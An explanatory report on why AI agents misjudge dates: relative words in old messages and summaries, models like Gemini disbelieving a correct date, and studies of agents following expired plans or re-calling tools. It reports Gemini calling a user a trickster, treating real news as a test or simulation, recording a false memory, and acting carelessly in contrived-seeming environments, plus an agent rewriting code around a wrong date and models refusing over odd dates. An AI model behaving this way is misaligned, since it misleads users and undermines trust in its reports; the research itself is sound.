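A harness can supply the right date and still leave the agent confused about when things happen. *The Agent That Read Last Week's Slack Like It Was Yesterday* (2026), an essay on agents that search old documents, explains why. In its main example, an agent finds a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, saying "we'll ship tomorrow" and starts writing launch announcements. The message is six weeks old, and the product has already shipped.

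The essay describes "tomorrow" as a pointer to a clock, because the word identifies a particular day only if the reader knows when it was written. If the search returns the sentence without its timestamp, the model usually counts from its own current date. It doesn't mention this assumption, so the user sees a confident answer. The essay estimates, without giving data, that 20% to 40% of the passages agents retrieve from chats, meeting transcripts and support tickets contain an expression like this.

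A compaction summary has the same weakness. Codex requests a summary that includes the remaining steps, which people tend to describe with words such as "tomorrow", "by Friday" or "in an hour". Suppose a user writes "tomorrow" on Monday, the model summarizes the conversation on Tuesday, and an agent reads the summary on Wednesday. The user meant Tuesday, but the agent would get Wednesday if it counted from the day the summary was written, or Thursday if it counted from the day it read the summary. The summary may not show which day is right.

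Instructing the model to interpret words like "tomorrow" carefully is a weak remedy. According to the essay, the model must identify the word, find out when it was written, work out the date and retain the result, and it can fail at any step. After a compaction, the second step may be impossible because the date of the original message is gone. The essay recommends writing the resolved date into the text while the message date is still available, for example as "we'll ship tomorrow [2026-04-03]". Programs such as SUTime and HeidelTime have done this kind of conversion for more than a decade. For a summary, the last good opportunity to do it is during the compaction itself, if the harness has kept the message times.

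Converting a relative date to a calendar date can also introduce errors. "Monday" is ambiguous near a weekend, as is "next month" on the last day of a month. A wrong calendar date looks more certain than the vague word it replaced, so the essay advises keeping the original date of writing alongside it. Dates matter more for statements that expire quickly. A promise to ship tomorrow is out of date within a day or two, while a technical limit on a service may hold for years.

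The essay's examples all concern retrieved documents, so applying them to compaction is an inference. A relative date word in a summary didn't cause the error in any of the Cursor, OpenClaw or Claude Code cases. In the June Cursor case, "today" came from a new user message and its meaning was clear, but the agent had the wrong date.

### A worked example

All three failures can occur in one job. Suppose an agent prepares invoices for a shop in a session that runs from Monday to Wednesday, and the shop's new prices take effect on Tuesday, 6 October 2026.

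- **Monday 5 October, 16:00.** The session starts, and the harness writes "Today is Monday 5 October 2026". The user types: "New prices start tomorrow. Use the old list until then." The agent runs the date command and gets Monday 5 October.
- **Midnight.** It is now Tuesday 6 October, and the new prices apply. Nothing in the context changes.
- **Tuesday 6 October, 10:00.** The user sends a message, and the harness compacts the conversation first. The clock reading and the user's original words disappear. The summary reads: "Use the old price list. New prices start tomorrow."
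- **Midnight.** It is now Wednesday 7 October.
- **Wednesday 7 October, 09:00.** The user asks for today's invoice. It should have the date 7 October and the new prices.

The result depends on what the harness did with its date line and how the summary stated when the new prices start. The table shows the result for an agent that accepts the text as written and counts "tomorrow" from the date it finds.

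| What the harness does with the date line | Date in the context on Wednesday | What "tomorrow" seems to mean | Prices used if the summary has "tomorrow" | Prices used if the summary has "6 October 2026" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses it in the compaction | None | Some day still to come | Old | Depends on the date the model guesses |
| Never changes it | Monday 5 October | Tuesday 6 October | Old | Old |
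| Rewrites it only at compaction | Tuesday 6 October | Wednesday 7 October | Old | New, but the invoice has the wrong date |
| Updates it with every message | Wednesday 7 October | Thursday 8 October | Old | New, with the right date |

If the summary contains "tomorrow", the agent uses the old prices in every row, even when it has the right date. Replacing "tomorrow" with "6 October 2026" still leaves it using the old prices if its date line is stuck on Monday. The invoice is correct only when the context has the current date and the summary contains the calendar date instead of "tomorrow".

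The first row resembles OpenClaw before its fix, and the second resembles Cursor as the June reply described it. Since February 2026, Codex has been designed to work like the last row. But it keeps recent user messages, so the word "tomorrow" could still appear in Wednesday's context even if the summary gave the date. A real agent might do better than the table suggests by noticing the date on a recent file, calling a clock tool or asking the user.

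The June reply also recommended starting a new chat for each day's work. In this example, a new chat on Wednesday would give the agent the right date but not the instruction about prices. The user would have to repeat the instruction unless the agent had saved it in its notes. If the agent had saved it as "new prices start tomorrow", it would use the old prices again.

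## Models that are told the date and do not believe it

The user or the harness can put the correct date in the context, but this doesn't help if the model treats the date as false, fictional or part of a test. This problem, date disbelief, differs from the OpenClaw and Cursor cases, in which the date was missing or outdated. Most of the recorded cases involve Google's Gemini models. The best known comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI.

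### Karpathy and Gemini 3

Karpathy tried Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. He told the model the date, but it replied that the year was 2024 and that he was trying to trick it. When he gave it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed details in the images as supposed proof. VOI's *Gemini 3 Surprised Now 2025, This Is The Cause* credits the story to TechCrunch, and BusinessGhana has a full account.

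Karpathy eventually noticed he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. With search on, the model looked up the news and confirmed the headlines he had shown it. The model has no clock, but it apologized and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong."

BusinessGhana attributes the episode to training data that ended in 2024 and to the missing search tool. The training data explains why the model initially assumed it was 2024, but not why it continued to do so after Karpathy corrected it. A likely reason is that all his evidence reached the model through him. Once the model had treated him as a trickster, any further article from him was also possibly fake, whereas the search results came from a tool. This is an inference from a single conversation, recorded only in Karpathy's own posts.

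If it is right, a context reset could make the model disbelieve the date again. Harnesses often clear old tool results first, and in this case those results had changed the model's answer.

### Doubts in the visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products display it. In an example from the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user was working on a script with Gemini 2.5, which attributed the script's 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine. The user then told it that the date was 3 April 2025.

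In its reasoning, the model compared this with its "internal clock", which supposedly showed April 2024. It listed four explanations for the mismatch: a typo, a sincere mistake by the user, a test of its awareness of the date, or a computer clock set to the wrong year. It considered a typo the most likely. It did not list the correct explanation, that its own year was wrong. The model then told the user that the date was 3 April 2024. It could have learned the day and month only from the conversation, so it apparently accepted those and replaced the year.

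Gemini 3 Pro produced more elaborate doubts in several examples that one user posted in February 2026. In each, the model had the correct date and a search tool. Its reasoning described news from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality, and the names of recent AI models as fiction. In one example, it cited the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that someone was testing how it handled a hypothetical future. In another, it suggested that the system clock might be wrong or that the user might want predictions.

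Search had settled the matter in Karpathy's case, but here the model treated the search results as simulated too. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. The main problem was that it spent time and tokens treating the present as hypothetical.

Gemini 3 Pro has also shown this doubt over longer periods in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents with their own computers pursue broad goals together for weeks. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz describe the model as believing that it operates in a "simulated 2025" and suspecting that it may be in a test. They are independent observers and call their account far from rigorous. They also suspect that a smaller model rewrites Gemini's reasoning before anyone sees it. If so, all such examples call for caution, because the displayed text is a paraphrase that may add its own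 tone or even ideas.

The AI Village agents also keep memories, and Kozobarich and Horwitz saw Gemini 3 Pro record a false version of a dispute about software bugs. An agent could similarly write in its notes that the year is simulated, and it would then read that again after every context reset, alongside the correct date from the harness.

### Errors in code and documents

Doubt about the date may do little harm until a coding agent acts on it. In *Dealing with the model date vs current date*, a Cursor user describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude that took the date to be 9 July 2024. The agent changed the user's code to treat any later date as a "future date". The user also complained that the agent didn't believe datetime.now(), a Python command that reads the computer's clock, was real.

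The post is a few lines long and got no answer. It doesn't show whether the agent ran the command and rejected the result, or only saw the command in the code. If the agent never saw the current date, this was an ordinary case of a model assuming a year from its training. The damage would be the same either way, because the changed program keeps mishandling dates after the session ends.

A model that doesn't believe the date can also mislead a user who is troubleshooting. A participant in the *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* thread describes using a model to solve a problem with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing user accounts. The model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date in the environment, which could send the user looking for a clock fault that didn't exist.

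Sometimes a model accepts the current date but still treats past events as if they were in the future. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, Karl_Ernst posted Gemini 2.5's comments on a long document. The model correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025, but it objected that the document described events from January to March 2025 as past and advised rewriting them as projections. The Stanford researchers found that supplying a year can change the year a model states without changing its verb tenses. This may help explain the error, although they tested other models.

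### Google DeepMind's 800-prompt test

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, from Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team, measures how often Gemini expresses doubt that the year is really 2026, which the team calls "date confusion". The team used 800 prompts that ask Gemini to summarize documents dated 2026, and an automatic grader checked the model's reasoning and answers for this doubt.

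The score counts expressed doubts rather than errors, so a good summary can count against the model if its reasoning questions the year. The post also doesn't mention whether the prompts gave the current date. If they didn't, the test measures whether Gemini accepts a document's date as genuine, and doubting that date is easier to excuse than rejecting one from the harness.

The team wanted to know why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the behavior. It trained several copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash, before any fine-tuning, on the same 10,000 prompts and varied only the source of the example answers. The prompts came from the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show date confusion.

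The copy trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro showed date confusion, but the copy trained on Olmo's original answers, which two other models had written, did not. Training on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 confirmed that the choice of teacher mattered. The copies tended to follow their teachers, but always expressed less doubt about the date than their teachers did. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

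The team then looked for the answers that caused the date confusion. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion. Using Olmo's answers for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed it.

However, deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. A copy trained on Gemini's remaining answers still doubted the date. Google DeepMind suggests that the model picks up this doubt even without examples that mention dates because it fits the rest of Gemini's persona. The team doesn't know which features of the remaining answers are responsible. A developer is therefore more likely to fix the problem by giving the model good examples of how to handle dates than by only removing bad ones. The team tried this only on Olmo's prompts, so it is unclear how well it would work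 in Gemini's own, much larger training mixture.

The problem may not be specific to Gemini. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader describes quickly comparing two of Google's open Gemma models with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The reader reports, without giving figures, that the Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. In the Stanford study, Qwen3.5-27B stated the supplied year every time, so a model that repeats a date on request may still question it during other work.

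### Possible causes

**Training data.** If a model's training data ends in 2024, everything in it about 2026 is a forecast, a plan or fiction. Real news from 2026 may therefore resemble fiction to the model, especially when the news is unlikely. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by claiming that crabs never existed, the model may fall back on its training data. A correct date could have the same effect if it seems to contradict that data.

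Old training data can't be the whole cause, because every model is used after its training cutoff. In Google DeepMind's experiment, all the copies of Gemini 3 Flash had the same pre-training, but only some showed date confusion. Missing knowledge of recent events can make the current date seem implausible, and the example answers in fine-tuning seem to determine whether the model disputes it.

**Reinforcement learning.** After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model further by rewarding successful outputs. This stage doesn't seem to be the source of the disbelief, because Google DeepMind lists date confusion among the traits of Gemini models that have had only supervised fine-tuning. The company's paper *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared such versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with the released models and found remarkably similar results across its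 safety tests, although it doesn't name date confusion as one of them.

Reinforcement learning could still be involved indirectly. A model can pick up a habit during it and then write the example answers used to fine-tune the next model, which then learns the habit too. The experiments show how Gemini 3 Flash can get date confusion from a teacher model, but not how the first teacher got it.

**Resistance to manipulation.** Developers train models to resist people who try to make them break their rules by lying about the situation. A model that applies this training too broadly might treat a surprising but true date as an attack. Gemini 3's replies to Karpathy fit this explanation, since the model accused him of trickery and searched his images for signs of forgery. But a model's stated reason for rejecting a date may not be the real cause. None of the experiments described here varied the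 amount of training against manipulation, so this explanation remains a guess.

**Suspicion of being tested.** Developers often test models in invented situations, and a date that seems to be in the future can look like part of one. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning cited the date in its prompt as a sign of a test. Kozobarich and Horwitz think Gemini's distrust of the date probably adds to its sense that reality is a roleplay. A model that already suspects a test could also be more likely to call the date invented.

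Google DeepMind's results offer some evidence that models don't learn date confusion from training examples that express suspicion of being tested. In 2,327 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping or deleting those examples changed date confusion no more than the team would have expected from the change in the mixture. The 734 prompts with dates had a far larger effect. The experiment didn't examine whether a strange date makes a trained model suspect a test in the middle of a conversation, so that remains possible.

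An agent that mistakes real work for a test may also misjudge the consequences of its actions. In some behavioral tests, Gemini has taken undesirable actions after reasoning that its environment was contrived, often because it treated the task as a puzzle or a harmless simulation. An agent that decides the date it was given is fictional might be just as careless with a real customer's account, though the cases of date disbelief above don't include such an outcome.

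### When doubt is reasonable

A user can type any date. If a shop's discount ends on 30 November and a customer tells the shop's agent on 2 December that it is still 30 November, the agent should not give the discount on the customer's word. A novelist may want a scene set in 2040, and a programmer may want to test how a calendar handles a leap year. In those cases, the model has to use the stated date for the task without treating it as today's date.

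Today can't be earlier than the end of a model's training data, so the model is right to reject a clock that shows 1970. But the training cutoff doesn't limit how late the date can be. People use models long after the cutoff, so a date one or two years past it is normal. Gemini's reasoning treated such dates as suspicious when they should have been expected.

A simple calculation shows how confident a model must be to justify doubting the date it is told. Suppose a model gives 2024 a 95% chance and 2025 a 5% chance, and a user says it is 2025. Suppose users name the right year 99% of the time and otherwise name the other one. The odds for 2025 start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The user's statement is 99 times as likely if the year is 2025, so the odds become 99 to 19, a probability of about 84%. The model should now accept 2025. It should keep favoring 2024 only if it initially gave 2025 less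 than a 1% chance. These numbers are invented, and a user who could gain from a false date deserves less trust than 99%.

More evidence should raise the probability further, but only if it is independent. A user who pastes ten articles could have forged all of them. A date line and a clock tool that read the same computer's clock will agree even if that clock is wrong. A recent news page that the model finds through its own search is better confirmation, because neither the user nor the computer's clock controls it.

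It also matters who can change the date and when it was last updated. A customer usually can't edit the system prompt, so its date should outweigh the customer's claim. But that date may be stale, and a user who corrects it may well be right. A fresh reading from a trusted clock is better than either, if the clock is set correctly.

Some models don't react sensibly even when they could detect that a date is false. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed the date in the system prompts of six open models and gave them four sets of tasks whose answers didn't depend on the date. Two dates that a faulty clock typically gives, 1 January 1970 and 1 January 2000, fall before every model's training cutoff. These two dates changed accuracy by between −6.2 and +5.2 percentage points, about as much as randomly chosen dates did.

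Zahran and colleagues also searched about 3.7 million date strings for those that changed the models' outputs most. A date in 1963 lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of following instructions by 20.8 points, and one in the year 3846 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on general knowledge questions by 36.5 points. The other four models had no statistically significant losses. The researchers attribute the Llama losses mostly to refusals that the dates triggered. Refusing to answer isn't the same as disbelieving the date, and the researchers didn't ask the models whether they accepted it. Still, 1963 and 1970 are equally impossible for these models, and only the 1963 date caused a large loss, so a model's reaction to a date is poor evidence of whether the date is right.

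### Google's remedy and newer models

Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese edition of its guide to writing prompts, includes a workaround for Gemini 3 Flash. It recommends telling the model to follow the supplied date and year when writing search queries, then adding "Remember it is 2026 this year." A second instruction tells the model that its knowledge ends in January 2025, which explains why what it knows may not match the current year. The guide gives no measurements of how well these instructions work. Developers who copy the first one will have to update the year on 1 January 2027.

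Developers can also tell the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth, as Google Cloud recommends for prompts that depart from real-world facts. This should make an agent more likely to accept a correct date, but the instruction applies equally to a stale or forged one.

Even Gemini doesn't always need such help. *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, a developer's report from June 2025, describes a test in which Gemini used the correct date once the developer's script supplied it. That was two months after the forum user's argument with Gemini 2.5. The type of request may explain the difference, since a model can use a date to complete a task without deciding whether the date is true.

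There is little evidence on newer models. Google DeepMind found date confusion in Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later model than the one Karpathy tried, and the reader also found it in a quick test of Gemma 4. Neither finding covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google documented in September 2026. Google's advice to remind the model of the year is specific to Gemini 3 Flash.

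## Models that know the date and still follow the old plan

An agent can use the right date to work out that an appointment has passed and still help the user prepare for it. This differs from date disbelief, in which the model disputes the date. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents follow the outdated plan when a user returns to a conversation after a long break.

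In one case, a user talked to an assistant on 1 March 2026 about a medical check-up booked for 9 a.m. on 6 May. On 5 June, the user returned to the same conversation and asked how to plan the evening. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, called a clock tool, got the correct date and noted in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago. But it still told the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

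### The same conversation on different dates

Su and colleagues wrote 19 cases of this kind in Chinese, including a visa interview, a thesis defense and a kindergarten admission. In each case, the agent has four notes: the booking, instructions on how to prepare, an unrelated invitation for another day, and the user's earlier plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow. The user always asks the same question, roughly "Given what you already know, how should I plan tonight?"

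The researchers change only the clock, setting it to 15 days before the event, one day before, 30 days after or 120 days after. The notes and the question stay the same, so only the passage of time can require different advice.

A simple rule gives the correct reading of the booking on each date. Let *d* be the date of the event and *t* the date on which the answer should be based. Normally *t* is the clock's date, unless the user asks for an answer as of another day.

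- If *t* < *d*, the event is upcoming.
- If *t* > *d*, the event is "passed-unresolved".

"Passed-unresolved" means the date has passed but the notes don't show whether the user attended, canceled or rescheduled. On 5 June, the agent should drop the preparations and give ordinary advice for the evening, perhaps asking which event the user has in mind. It shouldn't assume the check-up took place. This rule applies to questions about what to do next. If the user had asked when the check-up was booked for, "6 May" would be correct on any date.

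The researchers supplied the date in five ways:

| Condition | What the model gets | Dates tested | Responses |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Clock available | A clock tool, but no date | 1 day before, 30 and 120 days after | 210 |
| Date in message | The current date and time at the start of the user's message | 1 day before, 30 and 120 days after | 210 |
| Forced reading | A clock call and its result, inserted before the model answers | 30 and 120 days after | 190 |
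| Date relation | A note giving the current date, the event date and whether the event date has passed | 30 and 120 days after | 190 |
| Named date | A request to answer as of a stated date, which matches the clock | 15 days before, 30 days after | 140 |

This produced 940 responses from five models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its successor DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, hy3, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and qwen3-vl-plus. All except qwen3-vl-plus show their reasoning.

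Another model, GLM-5.3-flash, judged whether each final answer treated the event as still upcoming. It wasn't told which condition an answer came from, and it had to support each verdict with a quotation. Below, an "outdated answer" is one that treats an event as upcoming after its date has passed. The judge left some answers unresolved, so the totals vary slightly.

### Noticing the date without using it

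The models had little trouble with simple date questions, such as whether a given date had passed. In a separate test, four of the five answered 69 or 70 of 70 such questions correctly. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, answered 57 correctly. It misclassified 13 of 14 past dates, but when asked whether an event was still upcoming after its date had passed, it answered correctly all 14 times.

Most of the models also tended to call the clock tool when they needed it. The four that show their reasoning called it in 157 of 168 responses when they had no date, but in only 30 of 168 when the user's message included the date. Without a date, qwen3-vl-plus called the tool in only 1 of 42 responses.

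Models often read the clock but didn't change their advice. Su and colleagues found 40 matched cases in which a model read the clock both one day before the event and 30 days after it. All 40 answers correctly treated the event as upcoming on the day before, but 17 still treated it as upcoming 30 days after it had passed.

Across both later dates, 42 of the 92 answers given after the model read the clock were outdated, compared with 31 of the 32 given without reading it. Most of those 32 answers came from qwen3-vl-plus, so the comparison reflects differences between models as well as the effect of reading the clock.

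The four reasoning models produced 346 responses after the event in which they had the current date, either from the clock or from the message. A program searched the reasoning for phrases stating that the event date had passed and found them in 342 responses. Yet 120 of the 346 final answers were outdated, and the reasoning behind 116 of those contained such a phrase. Failure to notice the date therefore explains almost none of these errors.

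The overall rate was about one in three, but it varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted its own reasoning in this way in 58 of 87 responses, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in 53 of 88, hy3 in 5 of 87, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 0 of 84. In 16 responses across the study, the user could see the contradiction because the final answer included both a statement that the date had passed and a recommendation to prepare.

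Su and colleagues suggest three causes. The model may read words such as "tonight" in an old note as referring to the day of the new question. A model trained to be helpful may fall back on the most concrete material it has, here the preparation checklist. Finally, checking the clock may be a routine first step that has little influence on the rest of the answer.

The researchers didn't test these explanations separately, but their materials make the first one plausible. One note records a plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow, and the user asks about tonight. The note seems to answer the question unless the model accounts for its March date. The same problem occurs when a summary keeps the word "tomorrow" but omits the date it was written. Running the cases without that note would show how many of the errors it causes.

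A longer break didn't make the mistake less likely. With a forced clock reading, outdated answers rose from 18 of 93 after a 30-day break to 30 of 93 after a 120-day break. With the date in the message, they rose from 11 of 62 to 19 of 62, which could be due to chance. When the model had to call the clock itself, the rate stayed about the same.

The gap between knowing and using also appears when no calendar is involved. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models revise what they remember about a user after a later remark makes it outdated. For example, a user says they live in Seattle, and months later mentions setting up utilities in a new apartment in Portland. The researchers asked about each change in three ways:

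- a direct question about whether the old fact still holds
- a request that assumes the old fact
- a request for a plan that mentions neither the old fact nor the change

For changes like the move to Portland, Qwen3.5-27B got 76.0% of the direct questions right but only 39.0% of the planning requests. When the request assumed the old fact, it got 4.0% right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on all three, with 92.0%, 71.0% and 30.0%.

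Part of this gap may arise because the model has to find the relevant fact in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, and only the direct question points to it. Search difficulty can't explain the appointment errors, because those models had only four notes and had already stated that the date had passed.

Models scored very low on requests that assume the old fact, which could matter after a context reset. A compaction summary that lists "prepare for the check-up" among the remaining steps makes the same kind of false assumption. This is an inference, because neither study tested summaries.

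### What changed the answers

Su and colleagues matched responses by model, event and date, and compared each condition with one in which the model only had the clock tool available. Putting the date in the message reduced outdated answers from 71 to 28 of 118 matched pairs. Forcing the model to read the clock reduced them from 73 to 32 of 124, and the computed date relation reduced them from 73 to 0 of 123.

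The next table covers all resolved answers from after the event, including those without a match. Each cell shows the number of outdated answers out of the total.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | qwen3-vl-plus | hy3 | All five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clock available | 21/25 | 0/21 | 22/26 | 25/26 | 5/26 | 73/124 |
| Date in message | 11/25 | 0/26 | 17/27 | 2/28 | 2/26 | 32/132 |
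| Forced reading | 27/38 | 0/37 | 21/38 | 0/38 | 0/37 | 48/188 |
| Date relation | 0/37 | 0/38 | 0/38 | 0/38 | 0/38 | 0/189 |

Much of the benefit of a bare date comes from qwen3-vl-plus, which almost never checked the clock unprompted. Excluding that model, putting the date in the message reduced outdated answers from 46 to 27 of 92 matched pairs, and forcing a clock reading reduced them from 48 to 32 of 98.

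The forced reading helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash the least, reducing its matched errors only from 21 to 19 of 25. That model had already called the clock in nearly every case, so the forced reading added little information. Forcing a clock reading mainly helps models that don't call the clock on their own. The date relation also helped models that called the clock but didn't act on the result.

It is less clear why the relation worked so well. In Su and colleagues' results, the models answered direct date questions almost perfectly and had usually worked out that the event was over. This counts against their conclusion that working out the state of the event is the main bottleneck. It seems more likely that a statement supplied by the harness influences the final answer more than the same statement in the model's reasoning. The note also mentions the appointment's status before the model begins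 to plan.

The named-date condition supports this reading. When the user asked for advice as of a stated day 30 days after the event, none of the 69 resolved answers was outdated, even though no software had compared the two dates. When the current date appeared only at the start of the user's message, 11 of 62 answers were outdated after the same interval. Making the date part of the task may therefore work about as well as having software compute the relation. But the researchers didn't test the named date at 120 days or different wordings of the relation note.

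### Passed is not the same as completed

The date relation may have had a side effect. Of the 189 answers that followed the note, 102 contained wording associated with a completed event. A model might congratulate the user on finishing the check-up when the notes show only that the day has passed. If the user missed the appointment, an agent that assumes they attended won't suggest booking another.

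The true share of such assumptions is probably lower than 102 of 189, because the researchers counted them with a word list that also picks up hedged phrases such as "if you have already been". They don't report the same count for the other conditions, so models may tend to assume completion whenever they stop treating an event as upcoming, whatever the reason.

The note indicated that the date had passed but not that the outcome was unknown. Su and colleagues didn't test adding "no outcome recorded" to the note. A harness developer could easily make this change, since the software can check whether an outcome has been recorded.

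An agent can also be too cautious. Among responses in which the model had read the clock unaided, the judge rejected all 41 that still followed the old plan and accepted 41 of the 47 that had dropped it. It rejected the other six because they only asked which event the user meant and gave no advice for the evening.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and its predecessor

With only a clock tool, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave outdated answers in 21 of 25 cases and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. Both models called the clock almost every time and regularly noted that the date had passed. In the check-up case, the newer model had the same notes and clock reading as the older one, and it dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user wanted to plan for.

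With so few cases, the newer model's true error rate in this condition could still be as high as about 13%. But it also made no such error in 101 answers across the next three conditions, so at least one model can handle these cases without a computed date relation.

The reason for the improvement is unknown because much changed between the two models. DeepSeek's announcement of 10 September 2026 lists a new architecture, new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning (DeepSeek, 2026). According to DeepSeek's description of the model, the post-training methods stayed the same but the data changed, with large numbers of automatically generated agent tasks. Practice on such tasks could teach a model to act on what a tool returns, but nobody has tested whether it did so here.

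The older model is also hard to retest because DeepSeek has retired it and temporarily sends requests for it to the new model. Some developers may therefore have received the improvement without changing their software.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to other agents. The 940 responses are variations on one situation, because the cases are all invented, written in Chinese, and built on the same question and the same type of notes. The study includes no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and it tests advice rather than actions such as sending a message or canceling a booking.

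The scoring depends on automated judges. A second judge, from OpenAI's GPT family, agreed with the first on 366 of 379 verdicts about whether an answer treated the event as upcoming. That agreement is reassuring but doesn't replace a check by people. Individual results are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers repeated 48 selected cases, the verdict stayed the same across all runs in 35.

The study did not involve compaction or a restart. The agent's notes were complete, and the harness had picked out the right ones. An agent that reloads its notes from disk after a reset is in a similar position, but it may have more notes to sort through and less information about when it wrote them.

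### TicToc and the decision to look again

Whether an appointment has passed depends only on the current time, but other decisions also depend on how quickly information goes out of date. If an agent looked up a stock price and an airline's baggage rules ten minutes ago, it should check the price again before quoting it but can reuse the baggage rules.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a dataset called TicToc to test whether models make this distinction as people do. Of its 76 scenarios, 29 involve information that changes slowly or not at all, such as tax rules, 25 involve information that changes at a moderate pace, such as parcel tracking, and 22 involve information that can change within seconds or minutes, such as stock orders.

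The researchers wrote example conversations by hand and had OpenAI's GPT-4o produce more like them. After automatic and human checks, 1,864 conversations remained. Each ends with a question the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again.

Every conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. In the fastest-changing scenarios, these gaps average three seconds, three minutes and three hours. In the slowest, they average three minutes, three days and three months.

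At least five people judged each of the resulting 5,592 samples on whether the agent should call the tool. The researchers kept the 3,016 samples on which the annotators clearly favored one answer. The test therefore leaves out borderline cases, where a model could reasonably disagree with the majority.

The main score is the normalized alignment rate (NAR):

NAR = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

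Among samples in which people wanted a tool call, TP is the number in which the model made one and FN is the number in which it didn't. Among samples in which people preferred a direct answer, TN is the number in which the model gave one and FP is the number in which it called the tool. The first fraction is the share of needed calls that the model made, and the second is the share of unneeded calls that it avoided.

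Averaging the two fractions prevents a model from scoring well by always doing the same thing. A model that calls the tool every time gets 100% on the first fraction and 0% on the second, for an NAR of 50%, which is no better than guessing. A model that makes 60% of the needed calls and avoids 70% of the unneeded ones scores 65%.

None of the 18 models tested reached that level. The best score was just over 55% without timestamps and still below 65% with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted a call.

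Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when about the same amount of time had passed. They may have been using the number of turns as a rough measure of how old the information was. If so, compaction could disrupt this by replacing many turns with one summary, although Cheng and colleagues didn't test that.

#### Why elapsed time helped so little

In another test, the researchers had the software calculate the elapsed time and add it to the message, for example as "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better with this than with an ordinary timestamp, and the few that improved gained only 1% to 4%.

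This result doesn't necessarily contradict the large effect of the date relation in the appointment study, because the software supplied different information. "The event date has passed" means that the plan has expired, but after reading "Two minutes passed," the model must still judge how fast the information changes. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a closer equivalent, such as a line stating that the stock price is too old to use. The evidence for date relations therefore covers comparisons with a known date, not every decision that involves time.

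The models in the two studies also failed at different points. In TicToc, letting Alibaba's Qwen3 models reason before answering made little or no difference, and they mostly didn't consider the time. Their reasoning contained a timestamp in only 1% to 3% of samples and a word about time in 9% to 16%. The models in the appointment study, by contrast, nearly always considered the time.

The wording of the questions may explain part of this difference. "How should I plan tonight?" clearly depends on the date, but the last questions in TicToc don't hint that time matters, because the researchers avoided words such as "still". The Qwen3 models are also older and much smaller than most of those in the appointment study.

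TicToc contains some cases in which a model's behavior contradicts its reasoning. In 25% of samples, Qwen3-1.7B decided in its reasoning to answer directly but then called a tool. These samples accounted for 61% of its unneeded calls. In the versions with 8 billion parameters or more, the rate of this mismatch was about 2%. Size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, though, since the far larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B often contradicted its reasoning about appointments.

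#### Prompting and further training

Cheng and colleagues first used the system prompt to remind the model that the environment may change and that it should be aware of the time elapsed. This short reminder had almost no effect.

A longer prompt gave two worked examples. In one, a garden assistant that measured wet soil five minutes ago has no reason to measure again, but it should if four days have passed. The other made the same point about checking for exam results. The longer prompt substantially improved the scores of o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI reasoning models, but did little for most other models. A rule with examples can evidently help some models, but a general instruction to be careful about time isn't enough.

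Further training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. In each pair, one response called the tool and the other answered directly.

They also required a larger difference between the two responses when the annotators were more certain. If *S* is the average rating, from 0 for a direct answer to 3 for a tool call, the required margin is |*S* − 1.5|. A unanimous rating gives a margin of 1.5, while an even split gives 0 and so puts little pressure on the model.

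The researchers trained five open models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. The test scenarios were new to the models, so the models must have learned something more general than a list of which tools to call again. But the largest had only 8 billion parameters, and the experiment tested tool calls rather than the advice that follows them. The whole study dates from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to how the best current models perform.

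### Training the model or comparing dates in software

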